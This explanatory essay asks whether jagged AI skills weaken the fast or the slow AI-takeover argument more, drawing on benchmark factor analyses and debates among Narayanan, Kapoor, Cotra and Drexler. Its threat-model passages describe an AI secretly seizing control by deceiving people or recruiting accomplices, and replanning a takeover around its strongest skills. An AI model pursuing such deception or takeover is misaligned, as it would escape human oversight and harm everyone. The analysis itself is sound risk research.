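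Sutskever has the most direct experience of building these systems. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) dates to 25 November. He was puzzled that a model could do very well on difficult programming tests and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one. In *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he is reported as comparing a student who has memorised every trick needed to win programming contests with one who has a flexible grasp of the subject and copes better with open-ended work. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, and he expects that making them a hundred times bigger would help but not transform what they can do.

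But a model that generalises badly still generalises to some extent, and neither Sutskever nor Mitchell claims that every skill is separate. Mitchell reports that Sutskever has also argued that a network has to learn about the world, and about people's hopes and motivations, to predict their words well. Mitchell herself concludes that if models have any internal picture of the world, it isn't like ours. She points out that people have bodies, care about what happens to them and go looking for information, whereas a language model learns by passively predicting text. These differences make it plausible that models would be general in a different way from people, or that they aren't general at all.

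### The case for one ability with gaps

The deep reading is consistent with all of these failures. A broad ability is useful only when a system can take in the problem, keep track of its work and give an answer, and a weakness in any of these can make the system seem much less able than it is.

To tell the time from a photograph of a clock, for example, a model has to find the hands, estimate their angles and work out what time the angles show. A researcher could do the first two steps for it by telling it that the hour hand is 305 degrees clockwise from twelve and the minute hand is at 60 degrees. If the model then answered "ten past ten", its trouble with clocks would be in its vision, and it would still know how to tell the time, like a person who has lost their glasses.

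Memory can also limit what a system does. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains that multiplying large numbers requires holding on to partial results until they are added up, and that the standard way of training models on new tasks doesn't teach them to do this. Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads either, but we still think they understand multiplication because they can do it on paper. A model can likewise write out its intermediate steps or use a calculator.

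Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a more general limit on memory. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he said in February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", unable to go on learning from experience. An employee who forgot everything each night would make strange mistakes, however intelligent they were. Hassabis also thinks models are poor at planning over long periods. He said that companies would have to fix the unevenness in models' skills before reaching AGI, which he expected to take another five to eight years. His diagnosis suits the deep reading well because it explains weaknesses at many tasks by a few missing parts, though he wasn't endorsing that reading.

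This version of the deep reading predicts that if poor memory is holding a model back, better memory should improve its performance on many tasks at once, including ones that nobody trained it to do. The drugged person in Hanson's argument similarly gets better at nearly everything by sobering up. Burnham suggests in Epoch AI's list of big questions that models' general gains may come largely from being able to reason coherently over increasingly long stretches of text, which could be an example of this. If the contingent reading is right, developers would still have to teach the model how to use its better memory, one task at a time.

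A sufficiently general reasoner could also repair its own weaknesses. A model that multiplies badly can write a one-line program to do the multiplication. A model that reads clocks badly could write software to measure the angles of the hands, test it on pictures of clocks whose times it knew, and correct it until it worked. These are small examples of Bostrom's "indirect reach", in which a system acquires the abilities it lacks when it needs them. Such a system could fix its weaknesses before starting on a plan, and some of the fixes might take only minutes.

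To repair itself, though, a system has to notice that something is wrong, whereas Bhatia's model was confident in its wrong moves. The system must also be able to practise and benefit from doing so. The evidence on this so far is discouraging for the deep reading. In Epoch's EBR-bench test, an AI repeatedly plays a long, complicated board game. Models play reasonably well the first time, but as of August 2026 they had improved little, if at all, by playing again.

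In a more ambitious version of the deep reading, general intelligence is all or nothing. Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees suggests that a modest change in a brain can improve an enormous range of abilities. Some writers on AI alignment go further and hold that a mind either can form new concepts and build on them without limit, or it can't. In their view, nearly all humans can, and we fall short of superintelligence only because our brains have limited resources and we can't rewrite them. As evidence, they say that we seem able to make sense of what any animal does. If minds were just bundles of special skills, they argue, some animals would do clever things that we were fundamentally unable to understand. We might watch an octopus repeatedly get what it wanted and never be able to work out how.

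If this is right, a model's failures today are weak evidence of what it will do once it crosses the threshold. But critics reply that the threshold could be real without any sudden jump in ability, because the improvements that take a system across it may be gradual and may continue at the same pace afterwards. The view is also very hard to test. Its defenders accept that nobody could reliably use behavior alone to tell a weak general intelligence from a very capable system that lacks the special property. If so, neither successes nor failures would be strong evidence either way. The claim about memory is the better reason to take the deep reading seriously, because an experiment could disprove it.

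### What a failure shows

Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired person who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone, a psychologist, applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argues that before we conclude that a machine lacks a human ability, we need to make the test fair, for instance by putting similar constraints on the machine and the people it is compared with.

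The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf warn against two human-centred mistakes in judging language models. One is to overlook obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as confusing instructions, because they wouldn't bother a person. The other is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it uses a different method from ours. A model that learned to get the thousands digit right before the units digit learned addition in an unusual order, but it can still add if it ends up adding all sorts of numbers correctly.

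The distinction between performance and competence applies to successes as well as failures, though people who defend AI sometimes use it only to excuse failures. Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but did not have the competence people had thought. It was relying partly on rulers, which doctors had often included in photographs of malignant lesions. Exams designed for people have a similar problem, because they were written for candidates who haven't memorised a large part of the internet. Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from the study of babies and animals, where researchers spend years learning to design experiments that rule out such explanations.

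A question that spread online in February 2026 shows how this might work. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Metz reports a version from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, in which the car needs to go to a repair shop 50 metres away. Leading chatbots recommended walking there too.

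These models may give the wrong answer because they don't understand what a car wash is, but there are other possible explanations. Walking is the sensible answer in most conversations about whether to walk or drive 50 metres, so a model could give that answer out of something like habit while having all the information it needed to do better. The question is also misleading, since people don't normally ask about an option that makes no sense, and a person who was only half listening might give the same answer.

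A single wrong answer can't distinguish between these explanations, but a few more questions could:

| Follow-up question | If the model gets it right | If the model gets it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has to be at the car wash for the wash to happen? | It has the relevant fact and didn't use it. | It may lack the fact. |
| The original question, with a reminder to think about the purpose of the trip | It has the ability but needed a hint to use it. | The problem is more than a hasty reading. |
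| I'm returning a rented van to a depot 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | It can apply the same idea to a new case. | At best, it has learned the answer to one famous question. |
| I'm buying a sponge at the car wash 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | It takes the purpose of the trip into account. | It may have learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up. |

A researcher would have to ask each of these many times and in different words, because a model's answer to the same question can vary. The van and sponge questions are especially useful now that the original is famous. Developers may have trained newer models on the original, so we can no longer learn much from a correct answer to it. It would also help to ask people the same questions, in case they do worse than we expect.

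A failure is good evidence of a missing ability if the model had all the information it needed in a form it could use, had room to work, and still failed on many variations after a hint. Bhatia's nearly solved board meets most of these conditions. It used the same notation as every other board and required only one move, so the format wasn't hiding the model's ability. The model couldn't take a hint, but it had no other way of showing that it knew what to do. Failure to read a photograph of a clock is much weaker evidence until someone has tried describing the clock to the model in words. The kiwi problem falls in between. School problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter, so a model might know that small kiwis count and still assume that the five must be there for a reason. A sensible next test would be to warn the model that some details may be irrelevant.

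In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the defense that humans fail at the same tasks as models. He doesn't want an AGI that forgets to carry the one in basic arithmetic just because humans sometimes do, and he wouldn't trust such a system with global infrastructure. He is right that for anyone relying on a system, a mistake does the same damage whether or not the system could have avoided it.

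The difference matters for judging how dangerous a system is. If a model fails because it lacks an ability, its developer may need months of new training to supply it. If the model only needs a hint, a user or another program could supply one the same afternoon, so the failure offers very little reassurance. Such lapses would still hinder a long plan. A system that misread one step in a hundred, at random, would get through a hundred steps without a misreading only 37% of the time, so its success would depend heavily on how often it caught its own mistakes.

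## Four answers on whether both arguments are weakened equally

Suppose skills carry over from one domain to another less than many writers on AI risk have assumed. Both takeover arguments might then lose a lot of support, or neither might. The loss could also fall mainly on the fast argument, or mainly on the slow one. Published work supports each answer, but none of it compares the two arguments directly. It is about how quickly AI will spread or how companies will build it, so any conclusion about the comparison is an inference.

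### Both weaken: intelligence achieves less than people think

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that can transform an economy but take decades to do it. They argue that people can stay in control throughout, and they reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

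Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. They therefore compare an AI with people who have AI to help them, and they doubt that the AI would be meaningfully more capable.

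Chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In both cases they think chance accounts for most of the remaining errors, so greater ability would make little difference. They also give little weight to experiments in which people have almost nothing to lose by being persuaded. In one such experiment, an AI tried to get participants to donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

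If these predictions are right, both takeover arguments are weaker. An AI planning a sudden takeover would be no better at predicting its opponents' moves than they were at predicting its own. People whom an AI couldn't persuade to act against their own interests would also be harder to ease out of power over many years.

The essay's other main argument is about speed, and it counts against the premise that a takeover could happen before anyone had time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow adoption of those products. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from experience, but took over two decades because nobody could let them crash millions of times. Many organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, which an AI would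 have to learn on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. A system that found a much better learning method overnight would still have most of this work ahead of it.

Against the slow argument, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers watch over machines. Companies have a reason to keep control, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Competition sometimes pushes companies to neglect safety, but regulators have dealt with that before, in industries from meatpacking to aviation. Their modern example is Cruise, a self-driving-car company that took more risks than its rival Waymo, then lost its licence and fell behind.

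Uneven skills help this case. In April 2025, Narayanan debated the subject with Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. Narayanan told her that every job is a bundle of tasks, and that when AI takes over some of them, the job quickly shifts to the tasks AI can't yet do. Gaps in AI's abilities would then keep people involved.

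A slow takeover can also take decades. Cotra described a future in which humans are chief executives in name but have to let AI make all their decisions, because every competitor does. "I think we're definitely headed for that world," Narayanan replied, adding that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to companies today being unable to compete without internet access. But the internet doesn't choose a company's strategy. A chief executive who can't overrule an AI without losing to competitors has lost the control that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep, even if the AI is no better than a well-equipped human team.

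*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they acknowledge that one company could become so powerful that its mistakes would endanger everyone. Both exceptions matter for the slow argument, which is partly about armies and companies that no longer need people. Their essay weakens the fast argument more than the slow one, because only the fast argument depends on speed and on one system's overwhelming superiority.

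### Neither weakens much: today's gaps may not last

Both takeover arguments are about systems that don't exist yet, so a current model's trouble with clocks may be irrelevant to both. Morris and colleagues expect AI to stay jagged, but they acknowledge that jaggedness might be limited to one stage of AI's development, and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at.

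Cotra thought the unevenness might disappear all at once. In her view, the models of early 2025 were already superhuman at some tasks, such as coding, but worse than people at noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Companies could train those two abilities on games, code and simulations, where practice is cheap, and hope they carried over to everything else. After ten million rounds of practice on video games, she suggested, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer. If the same held for other occupations, a company could afford to train its model for nearly all of them.

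Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, gives another reason not to take comfort from failures. If a system is very uneven, its weakest skills reach the human level long after the others have passed it. Suppose an AI scores 40 points below the average person at reading clocks, 10 points above at law and 60 points above at programming, and all three scores rise at the same rate. When it matches the average person at reading clocks, it will be 50 points ahead at law and 100 points ahead at programming. Anyone who started worrying only then would be too late. Coey considers judging a system by its worst performance "closer to the opposite of caution".

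The clock example works only if all three scores rise together, and on the contingent reading, they need not. If each skill needs its own training, the AI could stay 40 points behind at clocks until someone paid to fix it. Narayanan raised this problem in the debate when he asked Cotra what would smooth out models' skills, since training on tasks with clear right answers seemed to be making them more jagged. Her main answer was that AI companies regard a general system as the grand prize, but that motive doesn't show they would succeed in building one. Her idea about video games could explain how they would, and Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill that a model had learned mostly in a laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking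 to the client.

Narayanan also described a small test that shows how hard it is to interpret progress. He plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he always wins. Early models could not explain why. One suggested that he must be very good at reading robot minds. The answers changed sharply between two versions of GPT-4, and he assumed that OpenAI had trained its models to be more aware of their situation. But the later GPT-4o answered as if it were human, which he called a regression. Another model, o3-mini, recognised that he was choosing his moves to beat it but still got turn-taking wrong. This gap remained even though the company had apparently worked on it, which gives little reason to expect other gaps to close by themselves.

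Anyone who dismisses today's failures as a guide to the systems of 2035 should also discount today's successes, which are a large part of why people take either argument seriously. Even a temporary gap could matter a great deal, because ten years in which AI could do AI research but couldn't run a company would be dangerous in a different way from ten years in which it could do neither.

### The fast argument weakens more: specialists are enough for a slow takeover

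The best case for this answer starts from a picture of advanced AI without a single powerful system. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating, designing aircraft or proving theorems, and one of these services is developing new ones. Together they could eventually do everything a superintelligent machine could do, though no single system would have all the abilities.

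Drexler argues that self-improvement doesn't require a general system either. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, building tests and searching for better network designs. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate these too, with a different tool for each. The technology as a whole would then improve itself, perhaps very quickly, without any single system improving itself.

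Broad knowledge also doesn't make a system broadly able. The best possible translator would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it could use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler expects that pushing a system to perform better will make it narrower and easier to contain, the reverse of what many people expect, because a system that has to do one task as efficiently as possible can't waste computing power on anything else. He writes that highly optimised tools for AI research will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

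In the world Drexler's model describes, no system could seize control suddenly, because the skills it would need, such as hacking and planning a campaign, would be split between separate services. A slow takeover could still happen, because it doesn't require any single system to have broad abilities. Drexler doesn't draw this comparison, but it follows naturally from his model.

Morris and colleagues similarly say that a jagged system may be a specialist that lacks the broad competence to carry out a complex plan across several domains, so it still depends on people for the parts it can't do. They think this arguably makes an autonomous loss of control less likely than with a smooth system. They also call for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real-world risks.

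A model Coey uses for the economics of jagged AI shows why relying on people would be a bigger problem in a sudden takeover. When a job succeeds only if every step succeeds, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of success at four steps of a five-step job but only 20% at the fifth. It then has a 19% chance of finishing the job alone. If a person who succeeds 90% of the time does the fifth step, the chance rises to 86%.

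A hospital can assign the fifth step to a staff member. An AI secretly trying to seize control has to deceive someone into doing it or find an accomplice, and anyone it involves might expose it. Very uneven systems can therefore contribute to a slow takeover, in which people fill the gaps openly and for ordinary reasons.

But Coey also expects people to redesign work so that it uses only the steps AI is good at. An AI could redesign a takeover plan the same way. If it was an extraordinary hacker but a bad negotiator, it could look for a plan that required no negotiation.

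Drexler's own report gives further reasons for doubt. Automated research could move so fast that the leading project gained a large lead over the next, and with it a decisive advantage in hacking, strategic planning or economic production. Whoever controlled that project's services might then be able to take over the world. They might also use the services to build one general, self-directed system. Drexler sees little practical need for such a system but thinks someone will probably build one unless others prevent it. He mainly hopes that by then the world will have used its AI services to prepare strong defences.

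He isn't much more worried about a gradual handover of decisions. In a battle or a fast-moving market, an AI's speed gives people a reason to let it act by itself. In strategic planning, speed matters less and the stakes are higher, so leaders can ask an AI for options and choose among them. Drexler expects them to keep that authority. They could still lose it in the way chief executives do in Cotra's scenario, where the AI's advice is so reliably better than their own judgment that any company whose leader ignores it goes out of business.

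The technology has also changed since 2019, and one language model now provides many of the services that Drexler imagined as separate systems. Looking back later at *Reframing Superintelligence*, he says that his abstract model still fits quite well, although language models have turned out very differently from anything he anticipated. Companies do run many copies of a model on separate, limited tasks, as he suggested. But if the same model can program, plan and persuade, the division between specialists depends on how people use it, and someone could remove that division without inventing anything.

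### The slow argument weakens more: AI research might come first

A slow takeover requires AI to do a large share of the world's work, whereas a fast one might begin with one kind of work inside one company. Cotra made this point to Narayanan. She said that replacing people in every job would take a long time because it would have to wait for the most conservative employers, many in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and law. She was asking instead where the first explosive consequences would appear.

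Her fear was that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up research on AI and computer hardware, and sell just enough to keep investors interested. They would see little reason to struggle to build a good personal assistant this year if a far more capable system could easily build one in three years. The outside world would see modest products and then, with little warning, a very capable system.

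AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known story of this kind. In it, a company builds an AI that programs better than any human, then one that does AI research better than any human, and finally one that does all mental work better than people. If skills arrive in that order, the process that the fast argument describes can start while most institutions still depend on people.

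Uneven skills are compatible with this story, and Morris and colleagues write that peaks in coding and related skills may be evidence that AI is beginning to improve itself. AI researchers often have to wait for engineers to implement an idea, so a model that excelled at engineering could speed up research even if its own research ideas were poor. A model could also schedule experiments and allocate computing power more efficiently, which would let researchers run more experiments on the same machines.

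The same paper gives a reason to think that unevenness holds back a slow takeover. It hypothesises that very jagged AI would complement workers more often than replace them, because people would still be valuable wherever the AI was weak. Smoother AI might change little until it was cheaper than human labour and then replace people quickly. The paper adds that uneven systems could still replace workers in some industries if their weakest skills were good enough. But if the hypothesis is right, persistent gaps would preserve the dependence on people's work that institutions are expected to lose in a slow takeover.

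The slow argument might be weakened more for either of two reasons. Gaps in AI's abilities could keep people necessary, which would be a problem with the argument itself. Or a fast takeover could happen first, which would make a slow one less likely even if its supporters are right about institutions.

The main objection is that a peak in AI research skill doesn't give anyone control of anything. Even in AI 2027, the AI is far better than people at nearly everything by the time it takes over, so the scenario depends on research skill leading to those other skills. Morris and colleagues also doubt that a peak is enough if a system's weakest abilities are very poor, because it probably needs some minimum of memory and planning to have much effect on the world, however good it is at mathematics.

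Narayanan doubted that companies could postpone contact with the outside world for so long. He told Cotra that AI can learn much of what it has to learn only by being used. He also thought companies had been forced to put more effort into products than they had wanted to. He agreed that he would substantially change his mind about how suddenly the rest of the world would feel the effects if AI systems inside the companies were rapidly gaining authority to lead teams and spend significant amounts of money.

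### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the number of routes to each kind of takeover matters. All the figures are made up. They are the chances that AI systems acquire the abilities a takeover requires, not the chances that a takeover happens.

Suppose that a fast takeover is possible only if transfer is strong, and that evidence of uneven skills lowers our probability of strong transfer from 0.6 to 0.3. The probability the fast argument gives to takeover then falls by half. If we also doubted the argument's other premises, that probability would be much smaller, but it would still fall by half as long as those doubts stayed the same.

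A slow takeover has a second route, because developers could train a separate system for each kind of work. Call the chance of that s, set it at 0.5, and assume that it is independent of transfer, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the other. The slow argument fails only if both routes fail:

P(slow) = 1 − (1 − t) × (1 − s)

This gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 when t is 0.6, and 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 when t is 0.3. The slow argument has lost about 19% of its support, compared with 50% for the fast one. This supports the view that uneven skills weaken the fast argument more.

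Now give the fast argument a second route as well. Perhaps a system could take over through research skill alone, by building or buying whatever else it needed, even if training in one domain did little for the others. Let r be the chance of that. The formula is the same, with r in place of s:

P(fast) = 1 − (1 − t) × (1 − r)

| Chance of the research route (r) | Fast argument when t = 0.6 | Fast argument when t = 0.3 | Change |
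| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −50% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | −35% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −19% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.79 | −10% |

When r is 0.5, the two arguments lose the same amount. When r is 0.7, the fast argument loses about half as much as the slow one, so the asymmetry reverses.

The table assumes that the evidence changes t but not r, when it could easily change both. Suppose a model becomes brilliant at programming while staying poor at most other things. That is a reason to lower t, but if Morris and colleagues are right about what peaks in coding may indicate, it is also a reason to raise r. If t falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while r rises from 0.2 to 0.6, support for the fast argument goes up slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72, so uneven skills would have made a sudden takeover seem more likely.

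The opposite is also possible. If a model programs brilliantly but can't do the rest of AI research because transfer is weak, r should fall along with t. If r fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the fast argument would drop from 0.80 to 0.44, a loss of 45%.

The figure for separate training, s, can also change. Someone who lowers t because the contingent reading seems right has also learned that separate training works, at least for skills that customers will pay for, and might raise s from 0.5 to 0.6. The slow argument would then fall only from 0.80 to 0.72.

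## Whether correlated test scores show a single ability

The calculation with invented numbers depended on t, the chance that skills transfer strongly from one domain to another. Correlated test scores alone don't establish a better figure for t. Thousands of language models have taken the same tests, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. On the deep reading, this is because a single ability affects all the scores. But scores can correlate for other reasons, and a model can have a very uneven profile even if scores correlate perfectly across models.

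### How component analysis works

Suppose many models take a mathematics test and a programming test, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.82. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line trend. *Principal component analysis* combines each model's scores into a single number that preserves as much of the difference between models as possible.

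The first step is to standardise the scores on each test, much as the jaggedness index does, but with the models' average and standard deviation instead of people's. Each test then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), so the total variance of the two tests is 2.

The second step is to combine the standardised scores, m for mathematics and p for programming. The combination with the most variance gives them equal weight:

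first component = (m + p) / √2, with variance (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.82) / 2 = 1.82

What remains is the difference between them:

second component = (m − p) / √2, with variance (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.82) / 2 = 0.18

Statisticians call these variances *eigenvalues*. They add up to 2, so the first component accounts for 91% of the variance and the second for 9%. Relative to the other models, a model that scores high on the first component is good at both tests, and one that scores high on the second is better at mathematics than at programming.

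The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would account for 50% even if the tests had nothing to do with each other. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is:

r + (1 − r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in standardized scores with two tests, 60% with five and 54% with twelve. Studies with few tests therefore tend to report higher percentages.

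Chance can also produce a large first component when there are few models. To check for this, researchers shuffle the scores on each test among the models, which removes any real link between the tests, and repeat the analysis thousands of times. They treat a component as unlikely to be due to chance if it is larger than at least 95% of those from the shuffled scores.

*Factor analysis*, a related method, splits each score into a part shared by several tests and a part specific to one test, then models the shared part using common factors. Both methods describe how scores vary together but can't establish why.

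### Why people's scores correlate

The debate about why test scores correlate is much older than AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 and that a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

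Spearman thought the correlations had a single cause, which he called mental energy. Later researchers who agreed that there was one cause proposed that it was fast or efficient processing in the brain, or one particular brain network.

Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916, that different tests use overlapping sets of mental processes. If a mind had 100 independent, equally important processes and each test used a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25. Their scores would then correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to what psychologists find. A factor analysis of a dozen such tests would show a strong common factor, even though there would probably be no process that all twelve used.

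Abilities may also reinforce one another as a child grows up. Reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, so skills that started out separate become correlated.

These explanations fit the same correlations but imply different results when someone practises one skill. If abilities reinforce one another, improving one improves others. If tests use overlapping processes, practice helps with other tests only to the extent that they use the processes that improved. If there is a single cause, learning a list of words might improve vocabulary and nothing else, because it leaves the cause unchanged. So even in people, a common factor doesn't show that practising one skill will improve others.

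Language models' scores could also correlate for other reasons. The scores of the hypothetical company A's models would show a perfect common factor because the company spent more every year on training each skill separately. Krakauer adds that all the models learn from much the same internet text, which could make their scores correlate even if they had no shared way of reasoning.

### One strong factor, with something left over

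In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. Studies of more models have mostly found one dominant factor.

For the published version of their paper, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models listed in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-duplicates, and removing these, including models with very similar names, left 591. They chose twelve tests to cover reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. The scores correlated positively, and according to Krakauer a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The knowledge and reading tests also shared a smaller factor of their own. Two less strictly filtered samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

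Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence or achievement, which is close to Chollet's distinction between intelligence and skill.

More recent scores show a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and the comparison with chance did not support adding a second.

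Burnham's component analysis for Epoch AI gives a lower figure, about half the variance. He used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so he estimated each one from the five models with the most similar results. This could make models look more regular than they are, because the estimates would miss a model's surprising weakness on a benchmark it hadn't been tested on.

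Burnham's second component was only borderline significant and accounted for much less of the variation than the first. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. This is the weak evidence from Claude models that he cites for the contingent reading.

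In a separate comparison, Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its rank in coding. (Epoch AI reverses the 0.79 and 0.68 in one paragraph, but its conclusion that agreement is nearly as high across categories only makes sense in the order given here.)

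Some of these pairs have only five models in common, so a single model can change the correlation substantially. If the best of five models on one test came third on the other, and the remaining four kept their order, the rank correlation would be 0.7 instead of 1.

This agreement is Epoch AI's reason for summarising a model in one number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines 41 benchmarks and can compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models link them. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

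score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

The index assumes a single capability, so it would give a model one number even if the model's skills were unrelated. But Burnham reports that the index's predicted scores are very close to the real ones, which would be unlikely if most benchmarks had little in common.

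Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the assumption more directly. They compared six possible structures, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. A structure with a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark accounted for the correlations between answers least well. A single general factor did better. The structure they favoured has a general factor and an additional factor for each benchmark.

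They also tested how well each structure could distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones on held-out data. Given one of each, the favoured structure identified the right answer 95% of the time, as did the six unrelated factors, compared with 90% for the general factor alone. So the general factor helps explain why benchmarks correlate, but someone who already has some of a model's results on a benchmark may not need it to predict the rest.

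### Models that improve together

Vocabulary and foot size would correlate strongly in a sample of children aged five to fifteen, because older children know more words and have bigger feet, but teaching a child new words would not make their feet grow. Release date could produce correlations between AI models' test scores in the same way that age does among the children. Epoch AI gives the example of a test with results ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

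Krakauer tried to remove this effect. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, but 19 models had complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component of these complete results accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component now accounted for 77%, and all the correlations were still positive. Shared progress had therefore inflated the common factor, but most of it remained after the adjustment.

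Adjusting for release dates doesn't account for spending, though. Two models released in the same week might differ a hundredfold in training cost, and the more expensive one would probably be better at nearly everything. A common factor that remains after the adjustment could still reflect differences in companies' budgets.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for the language model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). Standard factor analysis leaves size out because human test-takers have nothing comparable. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This removed the dominant factor and fitted the scores better than standard factor analysis,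 after adjusting for the complexity of each statistical model.

Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general scores, but with diminishing returns, and concluded that other characteristics must matter too. Even if size were the whole explanation, that wouldn't settle the disagreement between the deep and contingent readings, because a bigger network might have more of one broad ability or room for more separate skills.

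Krakauer also asked whether the common factor had weakened as companies began to build different kinds of model. He divided the models by release date and analysed each group on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Release period | Models | Share of variance in first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
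| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to every company following the same recipe in 2023, a bigger network with more data. After that, some companies specialised in code, and others trained models to reason at length before answering.

The fall to 64% is the most striking figure but also the least reliable. In Krakauer's shuffling tests with seven models and four benchmarks, about one shuffled set of scores in twenty has a first component of 64% or more. With only four models, this would happen by chance far more often. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the result statistically and presents it as a description.

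The earlier fall has somewhat better support. With the fifth benchmark included, the share drops from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. But this drop could have a simpler explanation than specialisation. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores differ less, and luck and errors in the test account for more of the remaining differences. Correlations can then weaken even if the underlying abilities are as closely connected as before. Krakauer warns that tests lose their value for this kind of analysis once leading models score above 90%.

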